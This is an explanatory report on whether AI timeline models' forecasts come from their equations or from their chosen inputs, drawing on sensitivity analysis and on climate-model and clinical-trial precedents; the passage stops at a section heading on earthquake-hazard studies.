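# Rerunning AI timeline models with independently elicited parameters: does the forecast come from the model or from its inputs?

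## What an AI timeline model is and what its inputs are

An AI timeline model is a set of equations, or a simulation, that turns estimates of inputs such as computing power, research effort and task difficulty into a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. In an early version of this approach, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 how many operations per second the human brain performs and calculated that computers would match it in 2010. In 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Recent models add spending, better algorithms and the help that AI gives to AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment and deserve the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models get.

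If a model returns a date of 2030, that date may come from its calculation, or it may just be a more precise version of what the people who chose the inputs already believed. Readers cannot tell which from published forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed ten timelines and found that forecasts from personal judgment tended to give earlier dates than those from explicit models. It could not tell whether the forecasters rejected the models' methods or accepted them but would have used different inputs.

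### Required and available capability

Most timeline models share a skeleton. A milestone requires some level of capability, available capability grows at some rate, and the model finds the date when the available level reaches the required one. The usual unit is effective compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The quantities are so large that modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In the simplest case:

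years until the milestone = (required OOMs − available OOMs) / OOMs gained per year

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* follows this structure with few additions. For each year, it multiplies the dollars a developer would spend on the largest training run (I) by the operations a dollar buys (F) and the multiplier from better algorithms (A). The milestone arrives in the first year in which A × I × F exceeds the training requirement, T. Spending is capped at a set share of world output, and algorithmic gains level off toward a ceiling, so some simulated futures never reach the milestone.

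Other models let AI speed up its own development, and then the growth rate is no longer a constant. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has one of the shortest versions:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. As effective compute (C × S) rises, f climbs along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. When f reaches one half, human researchers can focus on the other half of the tasks, with twice the labour on each. Software then improves faster, which raises f again. The model's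 forecast is the date at which f passes 99%.

The model's structure is its equations, which specify which quantities enter and how they combine. Its parameters are the values of α, ζ, β and the rest, which a user supplies as numbers or probability distributions. The distinction is not always sharp. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a user can change the shape of the growth curve by changing a number, which determines whether AI ability grows exponentially or superexponentially (with each doubling taking less time than the one before).

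The group ran into this difficulty in November 2026. It interpreted new evidence from METR as implying that AI was already speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Even the most aggressive of the group's distributions had given that less than a 4% chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) considered possible faults in the parameters and in the modelling in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, but reached no firm conclusion about which was responsible.

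### Simulations and medians

Nobody knows the parameters exactly, so most modellers give each one a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for every parameter, calculates an arrival date, and repeats the process with new draws to produce a forecast made up of many dates. The model median is the date by which half of the simulated futures have reached the milestone. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which date from 2023, the Direct Approach model had a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084, and 9% of its futures had not reached the milestone by 2100. An average would mean little here because some futures have no arrival date.

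Forecasters also quote another figure: the date that comes out when every parameter sits at its own median. The two can disagree. Take a milestone that needs 4, 6 or 12 more OOMs of effective compute, and growth of 0.5, 1 or 1.25 OOMs a year, with all values equally likely and the two draws independent. There are nine possible futures, and they take this many years:

| | 0.5 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year | 1.25 OOMs a year |
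|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs needed | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 6 OOMs needed | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 12 OOMs needed | 24 | 12 | 9.6 |

The median requirement is 6 OOMs and the median growth rate is 1 OOM per year, which gives six years, but the median of the nine results is eight years. A high requirement puts the date more than six years away at any of the growth rates, and slow growth does so at any of the requirements. A low requirement or fast growth alone does not guarantee a date within six years.

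The same thing happens in real models. One of the simple extrapolations in the November 2026 update gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation included parameter uncertainty. The difference can also mislead readers. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old single most likely year with its new model's date at median parameters (neither is a median of simulated dates) and reported the difference as a change of mind.

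### Two meanings of "prior"

A prior is what someone believes before looking at new evidence. A timeline model involves two kinds of prior. An input prior is the probability distribution someone gives to a parameter before the model runs, and a date prior is what that person already believed about when the milestone would happen.

Statisticians who work with simulation models in other fields draw the same distinction. *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (Alkema, Raftery and Clark, 2007) uses a United Nations epidemic model with four parameters, including the rate of infection and the year the epidemic began. Running distributions over those four inputs through the model produces a distribution over the share of people infected in each year, called the "induced" prior. Experts may also have views about the infected share itself, for instance that it was below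 10% in 1980. Such views give a "direct" prior on the same output, and the two priors might not be consistent (*Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models*, 2015).

Alkema and colleagues combined them explicitly. They sampled inputs, ran the model, gave zero weight to every simulated epidemic that fell outside the experts' limits, and weighted the rest by how well they fitted test results from antenatal clinics.

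A date prior is a prior placed directly on the output of a timeline model. It does no harm if it stays outside the model or enters by a stated rule as in the HIV work. Input priors belong in any timeline model, since without them there is nothing to simulate. A date prior becomes a problem when a modeller who expects 2030 gets 2045 from the simulation, decides that the growth rate was perhaps too cautious, and raises it. The new output now contains the date prior, unlabelled, and a reader who treats that output as further evidence for 2030 counts one belief twice. A modeller can do this in good faith. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously toward their existing views when choosing parameters, though they did their best not to look at the results.

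### Measured, extrapolated and judged inputs

How much room a date prior has depends on where a parameter comes from.

Measured parameters describe the present. For example, Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million. That figure started from a tentative guess at GPT-4's cost, but errors of this sort have a limited effect on the forecast. If the true cost were twice as high, available compute would be off by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and at a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year, the forecast date would move by less than four months.

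Extrapolated parameters project a past trend into the future. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI used an estimate that computer vision systems had become more efficient by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. The past rate comes from data, but it is an assumption that the trend will continue and that it holds for other kinds of AI, so Epoch AI multiplied the rate by a correction factor whose values came from a poll of its own staff. An input can also change category as evidence comes in. Until July 2023, for example, the whole estimate of algorithmic progress came from such a poll.

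Judged parameters can't be estimated directly from records, and the most important is usually how much capability the milestone requires. In the Direct Approach model, this depends on how much text a person would have to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. One component is the "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical one. Epoch AI drew on another internal poll to estimate this factor, got a 15th-to-85th percentile range of about 10 to 290, and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

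The AI Futures Project also acknowledged in December 2025 that only some of the values in its model rest on empirical data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". That version of the model relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR can measure today's horizon, and anyone can extend the trend. But the model also required an estimate of the horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

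Inputs set by judgment have the widest ranges. In *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model that links AI progress to the economy, the training requirement ranges from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. At one order of magnitude a year, with no speed-up from AI itself, the two ends of that range are eight years apart. According to METR, changing only the parameter that governs superexponential growth in the AI Futures Model could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

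Modelers also reuse inputs that were set by judgment in other models. *GATE*'s central value for the requirement, 10^36.5 operations, is a rough estimate from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which set the requirement by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. The values in METR's simpler model are what its author called "basically educated guesses", collected from other timeline models and from asking around. Two models can therefore agree on a date partly because both use the same person's judgment.

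### Which milestone

The models also differ in what they forecast. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach model both forecast transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some surveys use a more precise test for TAI, which is whether world output grows more than 15% in a year.

The superhuman coder (SC) is much narrower. This milestone comes from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the technical supplement to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. An SC is an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. It would make the company as productive as if every coder matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The AI Futures Model replaced SC with the automated coder (AC), an AI that can take the place of a company's whole coding staff. The efficiency requirement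 for AC is weaker, because the AI only has to keep the work going as fast as human coders would without AI, using 5% of the company's compute.

Medians for different milestones are therefore forecasts of different things. Sarma and colleagues report that in Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians are 69 years apart, although many readers would take the two descriptions to mean the same event.

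In the AI Futures Model, simulated futures that reach full coding automation early also tend to move faster from there to superintelligence. Because the gap between milestones varies in this way, adding a fixed number of years to the date of one milestone does not reliably give the date of another.

### Model output and final forecast

A model's builders usually know some of what it leaves out. An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view after adjusting for those omissions. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that supplied estimates for AI 2027, gives the reason for keeping this forecast separate from the model's in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*: working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

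In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's parameters, had a median of late 2030 for AC. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mostly because he allowed for possible mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model does not include. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his median in January 2026 was instead 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model does not include the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

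An all-things-considered forecast reflects everything its author believes, including any prior about the date itself, so a test of where a model's date comes from has to compare model medians only with other model medians.

### Three ways to repeat a forecast

Sarma and colleagues write that no one has systematically and independently replicated Cotra's model or Tom Davidson's "full takeoff" model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

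The least demanding way to rerun a timeline model is to run the same code with the same numbers. This catches programming errors, which do occur. In August 2023, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had produced extremely low training requirements in a small percentage of its simulations. But reproducing the published date shows only that it follows from the published inputs.

Building a new model of the same process is a much stronger test of the structure. METR's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out time horizons, superexponential growth and full automation. Its median for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and METR's write-up concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful evidence about the equations but weaker evidence about the inputs, because METR's inputs came partly from earlier models and its milestone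 is different. If the two models had disagreed, it would have been hard to tell whether the equations, the inputs or the definitions were responsible.

In the rest of this report, "rerunning" a model means keeping its equations and replacing its input values. Davidson's model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence with the values Davidson chose. According to the AI Futures Project, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. Changing the inputs therefore moved the forecast about a decade earlier. But Davidson's values and result were already public when others updated them, so we can't tell from this rerun what values people would have chosen if they had seen neither.

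## How a rerun separates the model from its inputs

The rerun of Davidson's model kept the equations the same, so the new inputs account for the whole change in the date it forecasts. The same reasoning applies to any timeline model rerun with new inputs and unchanged equations.

A model's median forecast is a function m(S, P) of its structure S (its equations) and its full set of parameter values P. A published forecast is a single value, m(S₁, P₁), so it can't show how much the structure and the parameters each contributed. Running the published equations with an outside panel's parameters gives m(S₁, P₂), and the difference between this median and the published one measures the effect of the inputs. Running different equations with the published parameters gives m(S₂, P₁), and its difference from the published median measures the effect of the structure. The remaining combination, m(S₂,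 P₂), shows whether changing the inputs has the same effect under both sets of equations.

### Crossing structures with inputs

Take an invented milestone that lies 8 OOMs of effective compute away. The model's authors expect growth of 1.0 OOM a year. An outside panel, asked without seeing that number, expects 0.4. If growth is constant, the time to the milestone is

T = R / g

where R is the number of OOMs required and g is the growth rate. The authors' value gives 8 years and the panel's gives 20.

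Now suppose that growth speeds up because AI helps with AI research. If x is the number of OOMs gained so far, one simple way to write this is

dx/dt = g(1 + 0.25x)

Growth starts at g and rises by a quarter of g with each OOM gained, so it has tripled by the time the milestone arrives. Integrating from x = 0 to x = R gives

T = ln(1 + 0.25R) / (0.25g)

With R at 8, this comes to 4.4 years for the authors and 11 for the panel.

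| | Authors' growth rate (1.0) | Panel's growth rate (0.4) | Effect of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 8.0 years | 20.0 years | 12.0 years longer |
| Accelerating growth | 4.4 years | 11.0 years | 6.6 years longer |
| Effect of the structure | 3.6 years shorter | 9.0 years shorter | |

The panel's growth rate adds 9.3 years to the forecast when averaged over the two structures, and acceleration removes 6.3 years when averaged over the two growth rates. These main effects don't fully describe the table because the two factors interact. The panel's growth rate adds 5.4 more years under constant growth than under accelerating growth.

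The interaction disappears on a log scale. Using the panel's growth rate multiplies the waiting time by exactly 2.5 in both rows, and adding acceleration divides it by about 1.8 in both columns. These factors are constant because each formula divides a function of R by the growth rate, g. The model's structure determines that function, and g only scales the result.

How much of a disagreement people can attribute to the model or its inputs depends on whether they measure it in years or as a ratio. Suppose a paper uses the accelerating model with its own growth rate and forecasts 4.4 years, while a critic uses constant growth with the panel's rate and forecasts 20 years. The gap is 15.6 years. If someone replaces the growth rate first and the equations second, the inputs account for 6.6 of those years and the structure for 9.0. In the opposite order, the structure accounts for 3.6 years and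 the inputs for 12.0. Either side can therefore attribute most of the gap in years to the equations or to the inputs by choosing the order. As a ratio, the gap is a factor of 4.55, and in either order the inputs contribute a factor of 2.5 and the structure a factor of 1.82.

Taking logs doesn't always solve the problem. If the panel also thinks the milestone needs 12 OOMs, acceleration shortens the panel's waiting time by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.8 with the authors' inputs. The effect of the model's structure then depends on whose inputs are used, on any scale. Caps on spending and ceilings on algorithmic progress, like those in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, create the same kind of dependence.

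The example treats 0.25 as part of the structure, but a modeller could equally make it a parameter and ask the panel for a value. If the panel answered zero, the accelerating model would become the constant one. The boundary between S and P is therefore partly a choice, and anyone who reports that "the inputs" explain a disagreement has to list which numbers the panel supplied.

The example also uses single numbers where a real model has distributions. This simplification makes no difference if only growth is uncertain, but with two or more uncertain parameters, the medians have to come from the simulation.

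### Swapping one parameter at a time

Replacing all the original parameters with the panel's shows that the panel's inputs move the date, but not which inputs are responsible. The next step is to replace the parameters one by one and record how far the median moves each time.

The order matters here too. Suppose growth is constant, and the panel expects 0.4 OOMs a year and a requirement of 12 OOMs. The panel's inputs then give 30 years, while the original inputs gave 8.

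| | Years due to growth rate | Years due to requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate swapped first | 12 | 10 |
| Requirement swapped first | 18 | 4 |
| Average of the two orders | 15 | 7 |

Slow growth adds more years when there is further to go, so the parameter swapped last is credited with the interaction between the two. Averaging over all possible orders removes this dependence on order. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members, and statisticians apply it to uncertainty under the name Shapley effects. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes an input's effect as its average contribution over all the orders in which it could join the others. The contributions add up to the total, as they do here, where 15 and 7 make 22 years.

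Each additional parameter doubles the number of combinations of the authors' and panel's values. METR's model has 8 parameters, which makes 256 combinations, and a computer can run them all. The AI Futures Model has 33, which makes more than 8 billion. For a model of that size, an analyst would have to randomly sample orders for swapping the parameters or swap them in groups, such as all those about compute.

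A shortcut is to swap one parameter at a time, returning it to the authors' value before trying the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls this one-factor-at-a-time approach the most popular practice in the literature, and criticises it because it never moves two inputs together. In the example, it would attribute 12 years to growth and 4 to the requirement, leaving 6 of the 22 years unaccounted for. Andrea Saltelli estimates that for a model with ten inputs, varying one at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. If the inputs' ranges form a ten-dimensional cube, every point reached by moving one input lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25% of it.

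### Sensitivity indices and ranges that are too narrow

Model builders often publish a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. If a parameter contributes little in this analysis, it might seem unnecessary to ask an outside panel about it.

The standard measure is the first-order Sobol' index:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

(The letter is conventional and is unrelated to the structure S.) Y is the model's output and X_i is one of its inputs. The calculation fixes X_i at one value and averages the output while all the other inputs vary. It repeats this for every value X_i could have, weighting each by how likely it is. The variance of those averages, divided by the total variance of the output, is the share of the uncertainty that comes from X_i alone.

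The total-order index adds to the first-order index the share that X_i contributes in combination with other inputs. When the inputs are independent, the gap between the two indices measures interaction. The Shapley effect lies between them, according to *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020), and the Shapley effects of all the inputs sum to the total variance. Calculating these measures for a timeline model takes little computing. A common sampling design described in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) needs N(p + 2) runs for p inputs and a sample size of N, so METR's 8 parameters with a sample of 10,000 would take 100,000 runs.

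In a timeline model, the variance of arrival dates, like their average, means little when some simulated futures never reach the milestone. An analyst can instead use an output that is defined for every future, such as whether the milestone has arrived by 2040.

A more serious limitation is that the index depends on the ranges the authors chose. Suppose that in the constant-growth model the authors are confident about growth, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in natural logs (about 10% either way), and much less sure about the requirement, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The variances add on the log scale, so growth accounts for 0.01 of 0.17, or 6% of the uncertainty, and the authors would report that growth hardly matters. But the panel's estimate of 0.4 OOMs a year is nine of the authors' standard deviations below their own, and using it in the model adds 12 years. If the authors had given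 growth a standard deviation of 0.9, which would put the panel's estimate one standard deviation from their own, growth would have accounted for 84% of the uncertainty.

The calculation is correct in both cases, but the index divides up only the uncertainty that the modelers included. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, point out that most research on sensitivity analysis takes the input distributions as given, although choosing them is difficult and uncertain. Earlier work that they review found that different distributions can change the ranking of the inputs. They reweight existing model runs to find the change in the distributions that would move an index the most. This takes little computation, but it can't show what the model does at values nobody sampled. Someone has to propose those values, and people who don't share the modelers'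 assumptions are better placed to do it.

### A precedent from climate economics

Economists who study climate change have already run several models with the same input distributions. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) used six integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate. The models differ a great deal. DICE has 25 dynamic equations and treats the world as one economy, while IGSM combines a full model of the earth's circulation with an economy of 16 regions.

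The study varied three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each modelling team ran its own model at five values of each input, for a total of 125 combinations. Gillingham and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to each model's results, drew a million values of each input from the common distributions, and used the surfaces to estimate the corresponding outputs.

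The distributions came from outside the models. The population distribution used projections by the population group at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, and the climate sensitivity distribution came from a published study that climate scientists recommended. No suitable distribution existed for economic growth, so the team surveyed specialists. They approached 25 and got 13 complete answers, each giving five percentiles for average growth up to 2100. The resulting standard deviation was 1.12 percentage points a year.

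With these distributions, the six models gave similar medians for warming by 2100, from 3.6 to 4.2°C. The standard deviation of the models' means was 26% of the total standard deviation. The inputs dominate more than that ratio suggests, because variances add and differences between the models made up only about 7% of the total variance (0.26 squared). The inputs also mattered more than the differences between models for carbon dioxide concentrations, emissions and economic output.

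The exception was the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, where the ratio was 0.80, or 64% of the variance. Only three of the models calculate it, and their medians were $18, $15 and $2. The $2 figure came from the FUND model, which uses a different formula to turn warming into economic damage. So even within the same set of models, whether inputs or structure drove the answer depended on the question. A finding about the inputs of an AI timeline model would likewise apply only to the milestone the rerun tested.

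The study only partly separated structure from inputs, because each team kept its own central values and the common distributions supplied only the spread around them. Gillingham and colleagues judged that shared central values wouldn't have changed the results, but the differences between models include some differences in central inputs, which makes structure look more important than it was. For example, the ratio for world population in 2100 was 0.28, even though most of the models take population as an input and have no equations for it.

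In the study, the models' projections were remarkably close at the teams' own baseline values. Gillingham and colleagues attribute this to earlier comparison exercises, after which modellers may have revised their models to give similar results. Away from the baseline, the models diverged sharply because they responded differently to the same change in inputs, which a comparison at the baseline alone would have missed. One extra degree of climate sensitivity added about 0.4°C to warming by 2100 in the least responsive model and about 1°C in the most responsive.

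The six models in the study represented technological change so differently that they had no common parameter for it. Each team instead adjusted its own model's parameters until output per person grew by an agreed amount. AI timeline models that define algorithmic progress or research labour in different ways would need a similar adjustment.

The other problem was that the teams had fixed their range of test values before the growth survey came in, and the specialists were much less certain than expected, so the test runs reached only the 83rd percentile of the final distribution. In checks with DICE, extrapolating worked up to about two standard deviations above the baseline. Beyond that, it overestimated warming, because the simulated world runs out of fossil fuel at very high growth rates.

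The choice of model can matter more than the inputs. In *Climate ambition, background scenario or the model?*, Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green used an extension of the Shapley method to divide the variation in published energy scenarios between the climate target, the background assumptions and the model. The choice of model explained most of the variation for some quantities, including hydro, solar and wind power. The average effects of the three factors left a residual, which was large for hydrogen and for carbon capture on fossil fuels, where particular combinations of target, assumptions and model gave outlying results. Al Khourdajie, Skea and Green conclude that policy guidance on those subjects is the least robust.

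For AI timelines, the nearest equivalent is a set of tournament forecasts from 2022 that researchers ran through two earlier models.

### One analysis under several experts' priors

Medical statisticians run a similar check in Bayesian analyses of clinical trials. They start with a prior for the treatment's effect and update it with the trial's data. Since the prior can influence the result, guidelines recommend repeating the analysis with several priors, including optimistic, pessimistic and sceptical ones. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* (Taylor, Puxty and colleagues, 2025) adds that if a different prior changes the estimate, one could regard the trial as not yet conclusive.

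The prior often makes little difference. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* compared early and standard dialysis for acute kidney injury. The estimated difference in deaths after 90 days was 0.13 percentage points with a neutral prior, −0.39 with an optimistic one and 0.64 with a pessimistic one. All three estimates are close to zero, and their credible intervals all stay within 4 points of zero. The estimates are similar because the trial had enough data to outweigh the priors.

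A trial in the 1990s tested whether a low dose of the drug pyrimethamine could prevent toxoplasmic encephalitis, a brain infection, in people with HIV. While the trial was running, and before they had seen any outcomes, five experts each estimated the probability that a patient on placebo would develop the infection or die within two years, then drew a distribution for the same probability with the drug. Statisticians converted the drawings into priors. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* (Brownstein, Louis and colleagues, 2019) describes how the statisticians later replayed the trial with the same equations and data but different priors. A flat prior, which favours no particular effect, gave the earliest warning that the drug was doing harm. An equal mixture of the five experts' priors gave a later warning, because all five had expected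 a benefit and it took more data to outweigh that expectation. Each expert's prior would also have delayed the warning if used alone.

This design is a rerun with independently elicited inputs, since the structure and data are fixed and the parameters come from people who hadn't seen the result. But a clinical trial's data pull different priors toward the same answer, and the more data there are, the less the choice of prior matters. Most timeline models have no such step and just pass their inputs through the equations. If two panels disagree about growth by a factor of 2.5, running the model doesn't bring them closer together. A model can use data to correct its inputs, as the HIV projections by Alkema and colleagues do. Otherwise, any convergence has to come from the evidence people used to choose the inputs or from the equations themselves.

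### Reading agreement and disagreement

A rerun gives two comparisons, one between the sets of parameters and one between the medians. It takes both to interpret the result.

| | Medians agree | Medians differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters agree | Shared evidence may pin down the inputs | The difference must lie in spreads, correlations, code or noise |
| Parameters differ | The structure ignores the inputs, or differences cancel | The inputs drive the answer |

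Suppose the panel picks nearly the same parameters as the authors and gets nearly the same date. The most natural explanation is that the available evidence leaves little room for choice, in which case the published forecast doesn't depend on who chose the inputs. This explanation is more convincing for parameters that can be looked up, such as the cost of a training run, where two groups ought to agree. If they agree on a quantity with no records behind it, such as the capability required for a milestone, the panel may have reasoned its way to the same value, or both groups may have taken it from the same earlier paper. The panel's written reasons can help to tell which. Either way, the agreement doesn't support the equations, since both runs used the same ones.

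If the panel's parameters differ from the authors' and the date changes as a result, the forecast comes from the inputs. The published median then reflects the authors' judgments about inputs such as growth and requirements, and a reader who doesn't share those judgments has no reason to accept the date. This result doesn't show why the authors chose their values. They may have worked backwards from a date they expected, or they may know more than the panel. Panel members can also have a date in mind, and someone who expects the milestone in 2060 may lean toward slow growth without having seen the model.

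When the parameters differ but the medians agree, the model may be insensitive to those parameters. In the invented example, doubling the requirement from 8 to 16 OOMs adds 8 years under constant growth but only 2 under accelerating growth, and sharper acceleration would shrink the effect further. The agreement between panels then comes from the equations, so it would have appeared whatever the panel had estimated for the requirement. It isn't evidence that the forecast is robust or that the panel supports the date.

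The forecasts can also agree because differences between the inputs cancel. Suppose the panel expects growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, half the authors' rate, but thinks the milestone needs 4 OOMs instead of 8. With constant growth, both sets of inputs give 8 years. Swapping one parameter at a time shows the cancellation, since the panel's growth rate alone gives 16 years and its requirement alone gives 4. Changing the model's structure also shows it, since under accelerating growth the authors' inputs give 4.4 years and the panel's give 5.5. This kind of agreement is fragile because new evidence about either parameter would change one or both forecasts, and they would no longer match.

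Cancellation also affects how an analyst should combine several people's answers. If one person expects slow growth and a low requirement, and another expects fast growth and a high requirement, both may forecast 8 years. Pooling the growth rates and the requirements separately creates combinations that neither person believes in, such as slow growth with a high requirement, which takes 16 years. The analyst can avoid this by running the model on each person's full set of parameters and then combining the dates.

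In the remaining case, the parameters agree but the medians differ. Identical equations and distributions would give the same median, apart from simulation noise, so the parameters probably agreed only in their central values. Brownstein and colleagues give an example from a model of how much carbon the vegetation of England and Wales absorbs. Setting every input to its expected value gave 9.06 million tonnes for 2000. Letting the inputs vary over their plausible ranges gave an expected value of 7.46 million, with a standard deviation of 0.55 million. The experts had in effect chosen values close to the best conditions for plant growth, so any deviation, up or down, lowered the result. Two panels could agree on every central value in that model and still get different answers because one was less certain.

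Correlations between inputs can have a similar effect, though it isn't always large. When Gillingham and colleagues made population and productivity growth perfectly correlated in DICE, the standard deviation of warming rose by 9%. If neither spreads nor correlations explain the difference, the two groups may have run different versions of the code.

### What contamination does to agreement

Agreement is evidence that the inputs are well founded only to the extent that it would be unlikely if they weren't. The Bayes factor for this is the probability of agreement if the evidence closely constrains the inputs, divided by the probability of agreement if it doesn't.

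Suppose a blind panel would agree with the authors 70% of the time if the evidence pins down the inputs and 20% of the time, by luck or shared assumptions, if it doesn't. Agreement then has a Bayes factor of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, so someone who started at even odds that the evidence pins down the inputs would end at 78%. Now suppose the panel saw the original answer before giving its own. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and they may defer to specialists, so agreement becomes likely even if the evidence is thin. If the 20% rises to 60% and the 70% stays the same, the Bayes factor is 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.2, and the same agreement moves even odds only to 54%.

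Contamination doesn't weaken disagreement as evidence in the same way. Seeing the original answer probably makes agreement more likely whether or not the inputs are well founded. If it raises the 70% to 90%, say, then a contaminated panel would disagree 10% of the time when the evidence pins down the inputs and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Its disagreement would then count 4 to 1 against well-founded inputs, compared with about 2.7 to 1 (0.8 / 0.3) for a blind panel. People who reject the original values after seeing them have resisted some pressure to conform. Reruns by people who knew the original result can therefore be informative, especially when they produce a different one.

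It is easier to find experts who haven't seen a result before it becomes well known. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial*, a study of medication errors, approached 34 experts for priors, and two declined because they had already seen the trial's results. In a small field with a few famous forecasts, far more people would have to decline. Even people who have never seen a particular model may have absorbed its inputs from earlier models or from colleagues. For them, the right probability of accidental agreement lies at some unknown point between 20% and 60%.

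### Spreads, small panels and simulation noise

Two forecasts can have the same median but give very different chances of early or late arrival. Suppose the original simulation and the panel's both have a median of 8 years and follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a log scale. The standard deviation, in natural logs, is 0.3 for the original and 0.9 for the panel's, because the panel is less certain. The original simulation then gives a 1% chance that the milestone arrives within four years, and the panel's gives 22%. The chances of a wait of more than 20 years are 0.1% and 15%. These differences would matter to a government deciding how urgently to prepare.

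The climate models show the same pattern. Median warming by 2100 was 3.75°C in DICE and 3.72°C in WITCH, but the 99th percentiles were 7.0°C and 5.6°C. Gillingham and colleagues found the results encouraging for the median but advised caution about relying on a single model for the rest of the distribution.

If both the centre and the spread differ, an analyst can replace them separately. *Integrating expert opinions with clinical trial data to analyse low-powered subgroup analyses* took a similar approach with a "community of priors", which included one prior that used the experts' opinions unchanged and another that kept their variance but moved the centre to zero effect. An analyst could run a timeline model with the panel's spreads around the model authors' central values, then with the authors' spreads around the panel's central values, to show whether the two groups disagree about the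 likely values or about how uncertain those values are.

The size of the panel limits what any comparison can detect. Suppose individual experts' waiting times scatter around their group's typical value with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A panel of five whose combined answer is 12 years would then have a 95% interval from about 6.5 to 22 years, which includes both the 8 and the 20 years in the invented example. With twenty people, the interval narrows to about 9 to 16 years, which excludes both. Finding no significant difference with only a handful of forecasters is therefore weak support for the original date. These intervals also assume that the people who answer resemble those who don't, which is doubtful when many decline. Only 13 of the 25 economists in the growth survey and 15 of the 34 experts in the medication study gave usable answers.

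Simulation noise is a smaller problem and easy to fix. With 1,000 simulated futures and the panel's wide distribution, chance alone would shift the median by up to about seven months either way. With 100,000 futures, this falls to about three weeks. Repeating the simulation measures the noise directly. Gillingham and colleagues ran theirs twenty times with a million draws each, and the standard error of median warming was 0.03% of its value. More draws can't make up for a small panel, though, because they still reflect only the opinions of the people on it.

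### Agreement and accuracy

A rerun can show that a date doesn't depend on who supplied the inputs, but the date may still be wrong. Both groups may rely on the same misleading trend, and any factor the equations omit will be missing from both runs. The expert panel in the pyrimethamine trial would satisfy most of the conditions for independence, because its members came from different professional backgrounds and gave their estimates separately from the trial's results. They disagreed about how common the infection was, but all five expected the drug to help. In the trial, patients who took it died at two and a half times the rate of those on placebo.

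## How to collect parameter estimates independently

The experts in the pyrimethamine trial gave their estimates before there were any results, but a timeline model's inputs and forecast date are usually public by the time anyone reruns it. The organiser of a rerun therefore has to keep the panel from seeing the published numbers and ask questions they can answer without knowing the model. Earthquake researchers met most of the practical problems in the 1980s, when two groups of experts assessed the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear power plants and got very different answers.

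### Two studies of the same earthquakes

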